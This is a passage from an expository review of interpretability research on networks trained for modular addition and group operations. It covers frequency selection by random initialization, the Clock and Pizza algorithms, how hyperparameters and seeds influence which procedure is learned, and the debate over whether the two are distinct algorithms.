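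Wang and colleagues also include weight decay, which adds a threshold. In the simplified equation, weight decay of strength λ gives dx/dt = x² − λx, so a value that starts below λ shrinks to zero and one that starts above it grows. With λ = 1.05, a value that starts at 1.0 shrinks to zero, while one that starts at 1.1 grows. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero while a few grew, and each of those few was concentrated on a single frequency. With weight decay, the initial weights can therefore decide whether a neuron grows or shrinks towards zero, as well as which frequency it carries.

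Squaring neurons make proofs easier but train poorly because, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the few neurons with the best initial match grow so fast that they dominate the output and the rest barely develop. The paper's main experiments therefore use ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. When each ReLU neuron started with a single frequency k, it mostly kept that frequency, but small amounts of its multiples, such as 3k and 5k, appeared in its input weights. The frequencies are therefore only approximately separate in these networks.

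### Why width changes what is left to chance

As mentioned earlier, a network with 512 such neurons trained on p = 23 uses all 11 available frequencies. This follows from the mechanism if each neuron settles on a frequency independently of the others and every frequency is equally likely. The expected number of frequencies that no neuron carries is then 11 × (10/11)ᴹ for M neurons:

| Neurons | Expected number of unused frequencies, out of 11 |
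|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0008 |
| 512 | less than 10⁻²⁰ |

With 10 neurons, the seed decides which frequencies the network has, whereas with 512 practically every seed gives all 11. Each neuron's frequency is still as random as before, so the number of neurons per frequency varies a little, with an average of about 47 and a typical deviation of six or seven.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, had reached a similar conclusion without following the training process. They asked which network has the largest *margin* for a given total size of weights. The margin is the right answer's lead on the question where that lead is smallest. For squaring neurons and the whole table, they proved that if a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single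 frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

For a given total weight, the right answer's lead is largest when the network uses every frequency, because leaving one out always lets some wrong answer come closer. In the example with p = 11, two frequencies with a weight of 1 each gave the right answer a lead of at most 1.30. If the network spreads the same total weight of 2 equally over all five frequencies, the right answer still scores 2, but every wrong answer scores −0.2, so the lead rises to 2.2.

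Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the proof to sums of more than two numbers. Each additional number quadruples the required width. For adding four numbers with p = 47, their theorem requires 2,944 neurons. They trained a network of exactly that width, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

The margin result describes the best possible network, while the lottery mechanism describes how training moves away from a random start. The two are connected because, when the weights are very small, reducing the usual loss is approximately the same as increasing the average margin. The margin result explains why single-frequency neurons are favourable and why a wide network should include every frequency. Only the initial weights can explain why the same neuron has frequency 3 in one run and 9 in another.

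The transformers of Nanda and colleagues had just as many neurons but relied on only three to five frequencies, which width alone does not explain. If each neuron had settled on a frequency independently, almost every run would have included all 56. The transformers also had more than 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113, but the theorem does not apply to them because they had a different architecture, used ordinary weight decay and were trained on only part of the table.

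Part of the explanation is probably that all the neurons of a transformer get their input from the same embedding. If the embedding loses a frequency, every neuron loses it, so the neurons' frequencies aren't independent. The results of Ding and colleagues fit this account. Their networks also have a shared embedding, and more circles survived on average when they lengthened it from 16 to 128 values. The hidden layers had 100 neurons throughout, so the increase came from the wider embedding.

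Weight decay also affects how many frequencies survive. When Ding and colleagues turned it off, all frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As they increased it from zero, the number of surviving circles gradually fell. This may be partly because of how weight decay measures the size of the weights. Doubling a squaring neuron's weights multiplies its effect on the output by eight. It also multiplies the neuron's penalty by eight under the measure Morwani and colleagues used in their proof, but only by four under ordinary weight decay. Ordinary weight decay therefore penalizes a few large neurons less than many small ones with the same total effect, which could favour a few frequencies over all of them. This calculation is for squaring neurons and may not carry over to a transformer.

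Having more frequencies also helps, even when the number of neurons is fixed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* constructed networks by hand with 128 neurons for p = 23 and varied only how many frequencies the neurons shared. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. The number of frequencies in a trained network thus seems to reflect a balance between this benefit and the resources needed to maintain each circle. The setup determines that balance, and the seed determines which frequencies the network uses.

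### When the options are not equivalent

For p = 15, renaming the numbers leaves three separate sets of frequencies, and frequencies from different sets could have different probabilities. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that all seven frequencies appeared about equally often among the 1,024 neurons of a network trained on this modulus. It also proves that frequencies have equal chances in every group where the order of the two elements doesn't matter, provided that each neuron's initial weights point in a uniformly random direction. The reason is unrelated to renaming. Such a direction contains, on average, as much of one wave as of any other, and the approximate training equations treat all waves alike.

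In other groups, where the representations differ in size, the chances differ too. When the researchers trained a wide network on the 24 reorderings of four objects, more neurons settled on large representations than on small ones. One would not expect this from the end result of training, because training increases a quantity they call energy, and a small representation can reach a higher energy than a large one. They attribute the outcome to the random starting weights, which typically contain three times as much of a 3 × 3 representation as of a 1 × 1 representation (measured by squared size), and to training, which amplifies the difference.

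The 6 × 6 representation never appeared in the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on five objects, though it should have been common there if an initial advantage of this kind always prevailed. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Chughtai and colleagues counted which representations the whole network relied on, not how many neurons carried each, and they used weight decay and a different type of neuron. Which representations are likely therefore depends on the training setup as well as on the group.

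The setup can also influence the order in which representations appear. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training as two alternating processes. Dormant neurons, whose weights are still tiny, maximize a utility function, and active neurons reduce a cost function. This describes features that appear one after another, whereas the equations for a single neuron describe frequencies that grow at the same time.

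*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies this framework to networks that combine two or more elements of a group. For the six symmetries of a triangle, the theory predicts that a network learns the 1 × 1 sign representation before the 2 × 2 rotation representation. Networks trained on sequences of two, three, four and five elements followed this order, and the delay between the two representations grew with the length of the sequence. The initial weights were also larger for longer sequences, so the delays do not isolate the effect of length.

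A representation that appears early need not be common, so this order is compatible with a preference for large representations in the final count. The order depends on how the experimenters encode the group elements as inputs, because the encoding gives each representation a score that can be adjusted separately. Experimenters can therefore give one representation an advantage by choosing an encoding that contains more of it than of the others. With a random embedding, that advantage would depend on the seed.

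## Do hyperparameters fix which algorithm is learned?

The networks described so far use different frequencies but follow the same procedure. If the training setup determines the procedure, changing the setup may change the procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by varying two hyperparameters of transformers that learn modular addition. Some networks used the Clock, and others used the Pizza, a procedure that nobody had described before. The two hyperparameters largely predicted which one a network would use.

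### Multiplying points or averaging them

Both procedures first place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, with w = 2πk/p as before. The Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two points. A transformer can do this in its attention layer, because attention multiplies weights computed from the inputs by other quantities that also depend on the inputs.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. By the standard formulas for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint has the coordinates

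(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends on the difference a − b. However, two sums with the same remainder can give opposite directions. With p = 11 and k = 1, both 2 + 3 and 7 + 9 leave a remainder of 5, but their half-angles are 5/22 and 16/22 of a turn, which are half a turn apart. Midpoints with the same remainder lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, which give the procedure its name.

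Taking absolute values removes the ambiguity because it ignores which side a point lies on. It also lets the network double the angle. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| has the same sign as cos 2t and is always within 0.17 of it. If t is half the angle of the sum, this expression approximates the cosine of the full angle, and a similar combination approximates the sine. In one small network without attention that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 hidden neurons did this computation for a single circle.

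The last step compares the result with each candidate answer, as in the Clock. Since w/2 = πk/p, the score of the answer c is approximately

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends only on the two inputs and reduces the scores of all answers by the same proportion, so the right answer still scores highest. But the signal becomes weak when the two points are almost opposite each other. For p = 11, k = 1 and a − b = 5, the first factor is |cos(5π/11)|, which cuts the signal to 14 per cent. For p = 59, the modulus in the experiments, the signal can fall below 3 per cent.

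Another frequency can make up for this. At frequency 2, the same difference of 5 gives a factor of |cos(10π/11)|, or 0.96. Using several circles therefore has an additional benefit for a Pizza network. When the researchers reduced the embedding of their main Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent, and their main Clock network reached 100 per cent.

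The Pizza network also had companion circles at twice the main frequencies. The midpoint on a companion circle lies along the line at the full angle w(a+b), so the network doesn't need absolute values there. With its sign reversed, the companion contributes −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is strongest for the pairs on which the main circle works worst. In a network examined after 600 passes, removing such a circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent, but by the end of training the companions hardly mattered. Companion circles may be another reason why the MLPs of Chughtai and colleagues so often had both a frequency and its double.

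### Two measures for telling them apart

The two main networks were one-layer transformers trained with p = 59. Model A had constant attention, which gives every input the same weight, and Model B had ordinary learned attention. Model A uses the Pizza algorithm and Model B uses the Clock algorithm, although one sentence in the paper swaps the labels. After the researchers isolated each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75.5 per cent. The correlation between the two formulas is about 0.90, so the second figure does not suggest that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

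Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify many networks automatically. One, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the same small change to the code for a or the code for b would affect an answer's score. It is the cosine of the angle between the score's gradients with respect to the two codes, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and answers. In a Pizza, the score depends only on the average of the two codes, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. In an exact Clock, the gradients point at the angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), and the measure averages to zero over all pairs.

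*Distance irrelevance* uses only the scores the network gives to correct answers. The researchers computed the standard deviation of these scores among questions with the same a − b, averaged it over all differences, and divided the result by the standard deviation over all questions. A value of 0 means that a − b determines the score, as it does in an exact Pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Exact Pizza | Model A | Exact Clock | Model B |
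|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 0% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

The values for the exact procedures follow from the formulas. An exact Clock gives the right answer the same score on every question, so calculating its distance irrelevance would mean dividing zero by zero. A high value in a real network only means that the remaining variation in this score has little to do with a − b, not that the network multiplies anything. The two measures identify a Pizza more reliably than a Clock, and Model B's 33.36 per cent is well above what an exact Clock would give. *On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms.

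### Varying attention and width

To move gradually from Model A to Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced a hyperparameter α, the *attention rate*. If M is the table of attention weights that the network computes and J is a table filled with ones, the modified network uses

αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is fully learned. The researchers trained one-layer transformers of width 128 with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a further set of runs, they also drew the width at random, between 32 and 512. Each model trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible questions for 20,000 passes. They discarded runs that did not reach full accuracy on the remaining questions.

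Networks with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock algorithm. The attention rate at which this changed rose with width, and the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. The researchers fitted that line with logistic regression, which in its usual form can only produce a straight boundary, so the line itself is weak evidence that the real boundary is straight. How well the line separates the runs is better evidence.

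They propose that the more prominent part of the network determines which procedure it learns. Strong attention favours the Clock because attention can do the multiplication the Clock needs. Widening the network makes its linear layers more capable, but each attention weight is still a single number, so greater width favours the Pizza.

The result at α = 1 is stronger evidence about training than the result at α = 0. At α = 0, attention cannot multiply the inputs, so the architecture almost rules out the Clock before training begins. At α = 1, a transformer could still learn to weight all inputs equally and use the Pizza, so the architecture alone does not explain why the Clock predominates there.

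It also has exceptions. The researchers trained transformers of width 1,024 with α = 1 and obtained a clear Pizza "after several tries", with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. If only the seed changed between these tries, the seed affected the outcome at this setting. In another run with full attention, a pattern resembling the Pizza appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

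The change from Pizza to Clock also occurred when the researchers used a different type of neuron, gave the two inputs separate codes, or added an equals sign to the input. But small networks without attention differed greatly depending on whether they added the two codes or placed them side by side. With the codes side by side, networks were less likely to form circles and generally had very high distance irrelevance.

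### Most networks are missing from the diagram

The diagram includes only networks whose embeddings form circles. These made up 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers, 9.95 per cent of those with two layers, 11.55 per cent of those with three and 6.08 per cent of those with four. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or along a curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add, and including them made the diagram noisier.

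For each of the four largest components of an embedding, the researchers measured how much a single wave could explain. They counted a network as circular only if the average was at least 99.5 per cent, so some of the excluded networks may have had nearly circular codes. Even so, attention rate and width predict the procedure only for networks with a circular code. Whether a network has one depends partly on depth, another hyperparameter, but one-layer transformers with and without circular codes were both common.

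The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the settings from that of the seed, because every run had new initial weights as well as a newly drawn attention rate and, in some experiments, a new width. Suppose a network with α = 0.50 becomes a Pizza and one with α = 0.51 becomes a Clock. With only one run per setting, we can't tell whether the boundary lies between these two values or the seed decided both outcomes.

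Training many seeds at each of several attention rates would answer this. If the attention rate alone determines the algorithm, the share of Clocks should jump from 0 to 100 per cent at the boundary. If the seed matters too, the share should rise gradually, and the range over which it rises would show where the seed affects the result. If twenty seeds at one attention rate all learned the same algorithm, the true rate of exceptions there would be below about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

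Some networks near the boundary may mix the two procedures. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network could use the Clock on some of its circles and the Pizza on others. In their abstract, they also name initialization, alongside hyperparameters, as a cause of which procedure a network learns. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that, among networks with circular codes, settings far from the boundary make one procedure much more likely than the other.

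### Changing the learning rule

*Grokking Can Be Steered* varies the learning rule, another part of the training setup, while keeping the architecture fixed. The researchers trained networks with nine optimizers (methods for turning error signals into weight changes) and with several other ways of computing those signals. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier procedure, and none produced the Pizza. With four of the rules, networks only memorized the training examples and stayed near zero accuracy on new questions for 15,000 passes. In this setup, the learning rule affected whether a network found a general method, but not which one it found. That may not hold for other architectures. These networks received their two inputs side by side, and in the networks without attention that Zhong and colleagues trained, this arrangement made Pizza-like measurements unlikely even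 under a standard learning rule.

### Memorized tasks or a general method

Hyperparameters and training data also affect which procedure a transformer uses to learn from its prompt. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The researchers generated between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains.

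Four procedures accounted for the networks' predictions:

| | Uses counts of single states | Uses counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds memorized chains with similar state frequencies and uses their tables | Finds memorized chains with similar transitions and uses their tables |
| Inference | Predicts each state as often as it has occurred in the prompt | Estimates a new table from the transitions in the prompt |

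For example, if state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 has followed it 8 times, inference from pairs gives state 7 a probability of (8 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 0.30. The added 1 and 10 give transitions that have not yet occurred a nonzero probability. Retrieval does better on the chains used in training, but only inference from pairs predicts new chains well.

To identify which procedure a network used, Park and colleagues shuffled the prompt, which destroys information about pairs of states but leaves the counts of single states unchanged. They also checked whether the network's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set. Networks trained on few chains used retrieval, and those trained on many used inference. After 839 training steps, networks trained on more than 64 chains predicted new chains almost as well as familiar ones.

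The procedure also changed during training. With 64 chains, the network first used inference from single states and then inference from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly moved to retrieval from pairs. Its predictions on familiar chains kept improving while those on new chains got worse. The length of training is therefore part of the setup, since stopping earlier or later can give a different algorithm.

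Several design choices moved the boundaries. Inference from pairs required 64 chains at the original width and 1,024 when the network was four times as wide. With two states instead of ten, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state table is much easier to memorize because it has only two independent probabilities, compared with 90 for ten states. Halving or doubling the batch size (the number of sequences per training step) made no significant difference.

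Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the four procedures and traced the parts of the network that perform them. For inference from pairs, the first attention layer records which state came before each position, and the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed them. For retrieval from pairs, the second layer pools information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which later parts of the network use to recall the memorized table.

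Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Above the lower one, inference from pairs forms before memorization. Inference takes the same number of steps to form however many chains there are, so the order depends on how long memorization takes. Between the thresholds, inference later gives way to memorization. The delay before this happens grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving the distance makes the delay about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, they expect inference to last indefinitely, because the network cannot reliably store the chains.

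Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, had already proposed a formula for when networks switch to memorization. They used three tasks: estimating the contents of urns from the balls drawn, fitting linear relations, and classifying items. Their formula weighs how well memorization fits the training data against how complex it is:

η = g · nʳ · ΔL − C.

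Here n is the number of training steps, ΔL is memorization's advantage on the training data, and C is its additional complexity. The constants g and r are fitted to the network's behaviour, with r below 1. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each procedure, then adjusted the estimate with a third fitted constant. Memorization has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) in the network's predictions, and the general method has the rest.

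Early in training, C dominates and favours the general method. The advantage of memorization grows with n, and the two are equal when n = (C/(gΔL))^(1/r). If r were 0.5, for example, doubling C would make the switch take four times as long. The researchers fitted the three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs and tested the formula on other conditions as well. Across 72 combinations of task and settings, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the linear task and did similarly well, by other measures, in the other two tasks.

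Wider networks memorized more, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. The formula represents this with a smaller penalty for complexity, but the researchers inferred that penalty from the trained networks, so the formula does not predict the effect of width from the training setup alone.

The formula also implies that, for any finite number of tasks, the network eventually memorizes if memorizing fits the training data better. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorization even with many tasks. Under Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold, this would not happen once the network runs out of capacity. The two studies used different tasks, and a very slow switch is hard to distinguish from one that never happens.

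Neither the formula nor the thresholds include the seed. If the seed strongly affected when a network switches, runs with similar settings would scatter widely, and a smooth formula with three constants would fit them poorly. The close fit is therefore indirect evidence that the seed has little influence here, though the evidence is weaker if all the runs started from the same weights. At the boundary, the formula predicts that each network will mix the two algorithms equally, rather than learn one or the other at random.

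## Are the Clock and the Pizza two algorithms or one?

Hyperparameters can select the algorithm only if the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Two papers from 2025 argue that they are the same one. If the papers are right, networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm, and attention and width change only how a network carries it out. The disagreement is partly about what the networks compute and partly about how different two procedures must be to count as separate algorithms.

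### Exact and approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both procedures as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 meets both. Because 7 and 13 share no factor and 7 × 13 = 91, every pair of remainders matches exactly one number in this range. A program can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

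Each of the two lists is a *coset*, here a set of all the numbers that leave the same remainder. A wave can mark a coset exactly if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave cos(2π·11t/66) equals 1 at every multiple of 6 and is lower everywhere else. The modulus 67 is prime, so it has no such cosets, but the same frequency comes close:

| Number t | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
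|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modulus 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.930 | 0.892 |

McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an *approximate coset*. It can start from any number and proceeds in steps of the size that moves the wave by the smallest possible fraction of a turn, which is 6 here. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together single out the right answer, as the two remainders did for 91. The Clock and the Pizza would then be two implementations of the same algorithm, much as programmers can write one search algorithm with different data structures.

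To check this, the researchers trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, giving the transformers either constant or fully learned attention. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Over a wide range of settings, the networks still answered every question correctly when the researchers replaced each neuron's input with fitted waves. First-layer neurons needed only one wave in a plus one wave in b, both at the same frequency. Sums of such waves were enough for the deeper layers of MLPs too, but the deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b, which are the products that the Clock computes.

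The same paper offers an explanation for the strange curves that Zhong and colleagues saw in some embeddings. Researchers usually plot two components of an embedding against each other, which gives a circle only if both have the same frequency. In one network for modulus 91, every non-circular plot combined two different frequencies. Mismatched frequencies explain the plots better than they explain why so many networks were missing from the diagram of Clocks and Pizzas, because Zhong and colleagues tested how well a single wave fitted each component separately. A network with pure waves would have passed that test whichever components they plotted together.

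### How many frequencies are enough?

The Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a modulus n into at most about log n parts, since each factor is at least 2. McCracken and colleagues derive a similar number for networks that use random frequencies. If the score is the sum of cosines given earlier and the network has m frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

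m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n, or more than 4.7 frequencies for n = 113. With ρ = 0.95, the bound rises to 7.0. The formula therefore predicts how the number of frequencies grows with n better than it predicts the exact number. Between n = 59 and n = 4,013, the modulus grows 68-fold, while ln n only doubles, from 4.1 to 8.3. The researchers counted frequencies in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and in MLPs with moduli up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well.

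The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, so the formula is only an estimate. The growth also depends on the setup. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

Some networks use even fewer frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes MLPs trained on addition with p = 97 whose embeddings and output weights both settle on a single circle, where the formula suggests four or five. The paper's explanation is that placing all 97 answers equally far apart would take 96 dimensions, which weight decay penalizes, and would reduce the loss only slightly further. Above a certain strength of weight decay, the circle is therefore the better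 compromise. McCracken and colleagues had also seen networks with one frequency, but only rarely and at the edge of their hyperparameter search.

### Discs and doughnuts

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues from the shape of the networks' internal codes. In its model, a first-layer neuron with frequency k receives the input

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + χ),

where w = 2πk/p and the phases φ and χ are the neuron's own. Take all the neurons with one frequency, and let each question (a, b) be a point whose coordinates are their inputs. If every neuron has φ = χ, the inputs depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. The points then lie on a flat disc, the same one that the Pizza uses. If φ and χ are unrelated, the inputs depend on four quantities (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two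 cosines and the two sines turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

The researchers trained 703 networks with one hidden layer for each of four architectures, all with p = 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention; one added the codes of the two numbers, and the other placed them side by side. For every neuron, the researchers recorded the question that activated it most strongly. They compared the distributions of these questions between architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. It was 0.024 or 0.034 between the two transformers (the paper gives both values) and 0.289 between the two architectures without attention.

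They also examined Zhong and colleagues' two main example networks. In a group of neurons from Model B, the Clock network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc like the one in the Pizza network. Only the architecture that places the codes side by side produced a torus, with four dimensions that each explained about a quarter of the variance.

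For deeper networks, the researchers counted connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. These counts are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. They trained networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each. The first layer was usually a disc in three of the architectures and a torus in the fourth. After the first layer, all four moved towards a circle. The method also classified some of the final scores as discs, but it had missed a small hole in every case the researchers checked by hand.

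They conclude that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the intermediate shapes. The map takes the positions of a and b on their circles to the position of a + b. But any network that encodes its inputs and answers on circles must compute this map to answer correctly, so the shared map is little evidence of how the networks add. The intermediate shapes are more informative, because the projection from torus to disc discards information. All questions are equally far from the centre on the torus, but on the disc, questions whose two numbers are nearly opposite each other land close to the centre, where the Pizza is weak.

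The finding about Model B is harder to reconcile with there being two algorithms, because it concerns what the network does. According to the study, the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these architectures. If so, Zhong and colleagues classified some of their networks wrongly, but the Clock and the Pizza would still be different algorithms.

### Different operations and different mistakes

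The first argument for two algorithms is that they require different operations. The Clock multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, while the Pizza needs only sums and absolute values. They should therefore fail on different questions. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from a network's embedding.

Under the Pizza formula, the failures should occur where the factor |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| is closest to zero, which happens at different values of a − b for each frequency k. The main circles of Model A, the Pizza network, had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. With p = 59, a network reduced to frequency 17 should be least accurate when a − b is 26 or 33. For frequency 3 those values are 10 and 49, and for frequency 44 they are 2 and 57. Consistent with this, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, which depended on the frequency of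 the remaining circle.

Model B's scores varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts, and its accuracy did not vary with a − b. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network added the angles precisely but compared the result with the candidate answers less precisely when only one circle was left.

If Model B has the Pizza's disc, we would expect it to make the Pizza's mistakes, but it does not. The remaining 1 per cent of the variance may explain why. A component with 1 per cent of the variance has about a tenth of the typical amplitude, whereas the Pizza's signal can fall below 3 per cent of its maximum on the hardest questions. A small amount of multiplication could therefore determine the answers to those questions. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that in transformers with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also carry a wave in a + b, which would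 fit this explanation. Networks of this kind may be mostly Pizza, with enough of the Clock to answer the questions on which the Pizza's signal is weak.

The study's own measurements also show that some difference remains between the two transformers. The study recalculated gradient symmetricity (how similarly a score responds to small changes in the codes for a and b) for every combination of inputs and answer. The maximum mean discrepancy between constant and learned attention was 0.775 for this measure, far higher than for the locations of the neurons' peaks. The two populations therefore respond differently to changes, but their ranges overlap, so the measure can't classify every network.

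### Matrices or cosets

Researchers have similarly disagreed about networks that combine reorderings of objects. Chughtai and colleagues reported that these networks convert each reordering into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for five and six objects and found no need for matrix multiplication.

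They describe neurons that can check, for example, whether two reorderings, one after the other, move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first moves it from place 5 to some place x, and the second brings whatever is in some place y to place 1. The object therefore ends up in place 1 exactly if x = y. One neuron receives 2x − 6 from the first reordering and 6 − 2y from the second. These add up to 2(x − y), which is zero only if x = y. The neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect when x is smaller than y. Both neurons output zero if x = y, and one of them is active otherwise.

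All reorderings that move an object from place 5 to the same place x form a coset, so such a neuron's output depends only on which cosets its two inputs belong to. There are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and the pairs that apply to a reordering distinguish it from the other 119. Nearly every neuron that Stander and colleagues examined responded to cosets of some kind, although not always to these.

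Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) found a structure that both papers had missed. The standard representation of the reorderings of five objects uses 4 × 4 matrices, which rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space just as the reorderings rearrange the objects. A neuron that responds to where one of these vectors goes therefore uses both a representation and a coset. For four objects, the vectors that Wu and colleagues extracted from a network's weights were the corners of a tetrahedron.

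They then tested the explanations by writing a program that uses an explanation of a network to calculate a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A wrong explanation can make this minimum uselessly low but can never push it above the true accuracy. For five objects, the program ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 questions, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. The researchers could not obtain a useful guarantee for any network using only the explanations from the two earlier papers. The other 55 per cent of networks may still work the same way, because the program may overestimate how much a network's deviations from the ideal could matter.

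### When are two algorithms the same?

Computer scientists don't agree on when two algorithms are the same. In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue against the common view that an algorithm is what all equivalent programs share, because they think no suitable definition of "equivalent" exists. Networks between the Clock and the Pizza illustrate one difficulty. If we raise the attention rate in very small steps, each network may be so similar to the last that we would call their algorithms the same. But if the algorithm stays the same at every step, the Clock and the Pizza must be the same algorithm too.

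Stricter definitions avoid this by separating almost everything. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) counts two algorithms as equivalent only if they have the same possible states and behave the same way in every situation. By that standard, Nanda and colleagues' five networks would have five different algorithms, because each uses different circles. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) identifies an algorithm with the sequences of steps it produces, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza would still differ, since only the Clock's sequence contains a multiplication of the two inputs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich's earlier paper, defines a metric for how far apart two algorithms are.

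The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level the procedure it uses, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry out the procedure. McCracken and colleagues place their shared algorithm at the computational level, but they also specify waves, frequencies and a way of combining them, which belong to the algorithmic level. Without these details their claim would be trivial, because all networks that add correctly solve the same problem.

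This danger arises with any training outcome. The setup fixes every outcome if we describe it coarsely enough. For example, "the network adds correctly" is true for every seed once researchers have discarded the runs that failed. With enough detail in the description, every outcome depends on the seed.

One way to choose between descriptions is to compare what we can predict from them. A class of algorithms is useful if knowing that a network belongs to it lets us predict something that we did not use to define the class, and if that prediction would fail for networks outside it. The prediction could be about mistakes, growth with the size of the task, or the effect of removing parts. The class of networks that add correctly fails this test, because all we can predict from membership is that the answers will be correct.

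### Putting the proposals to the test

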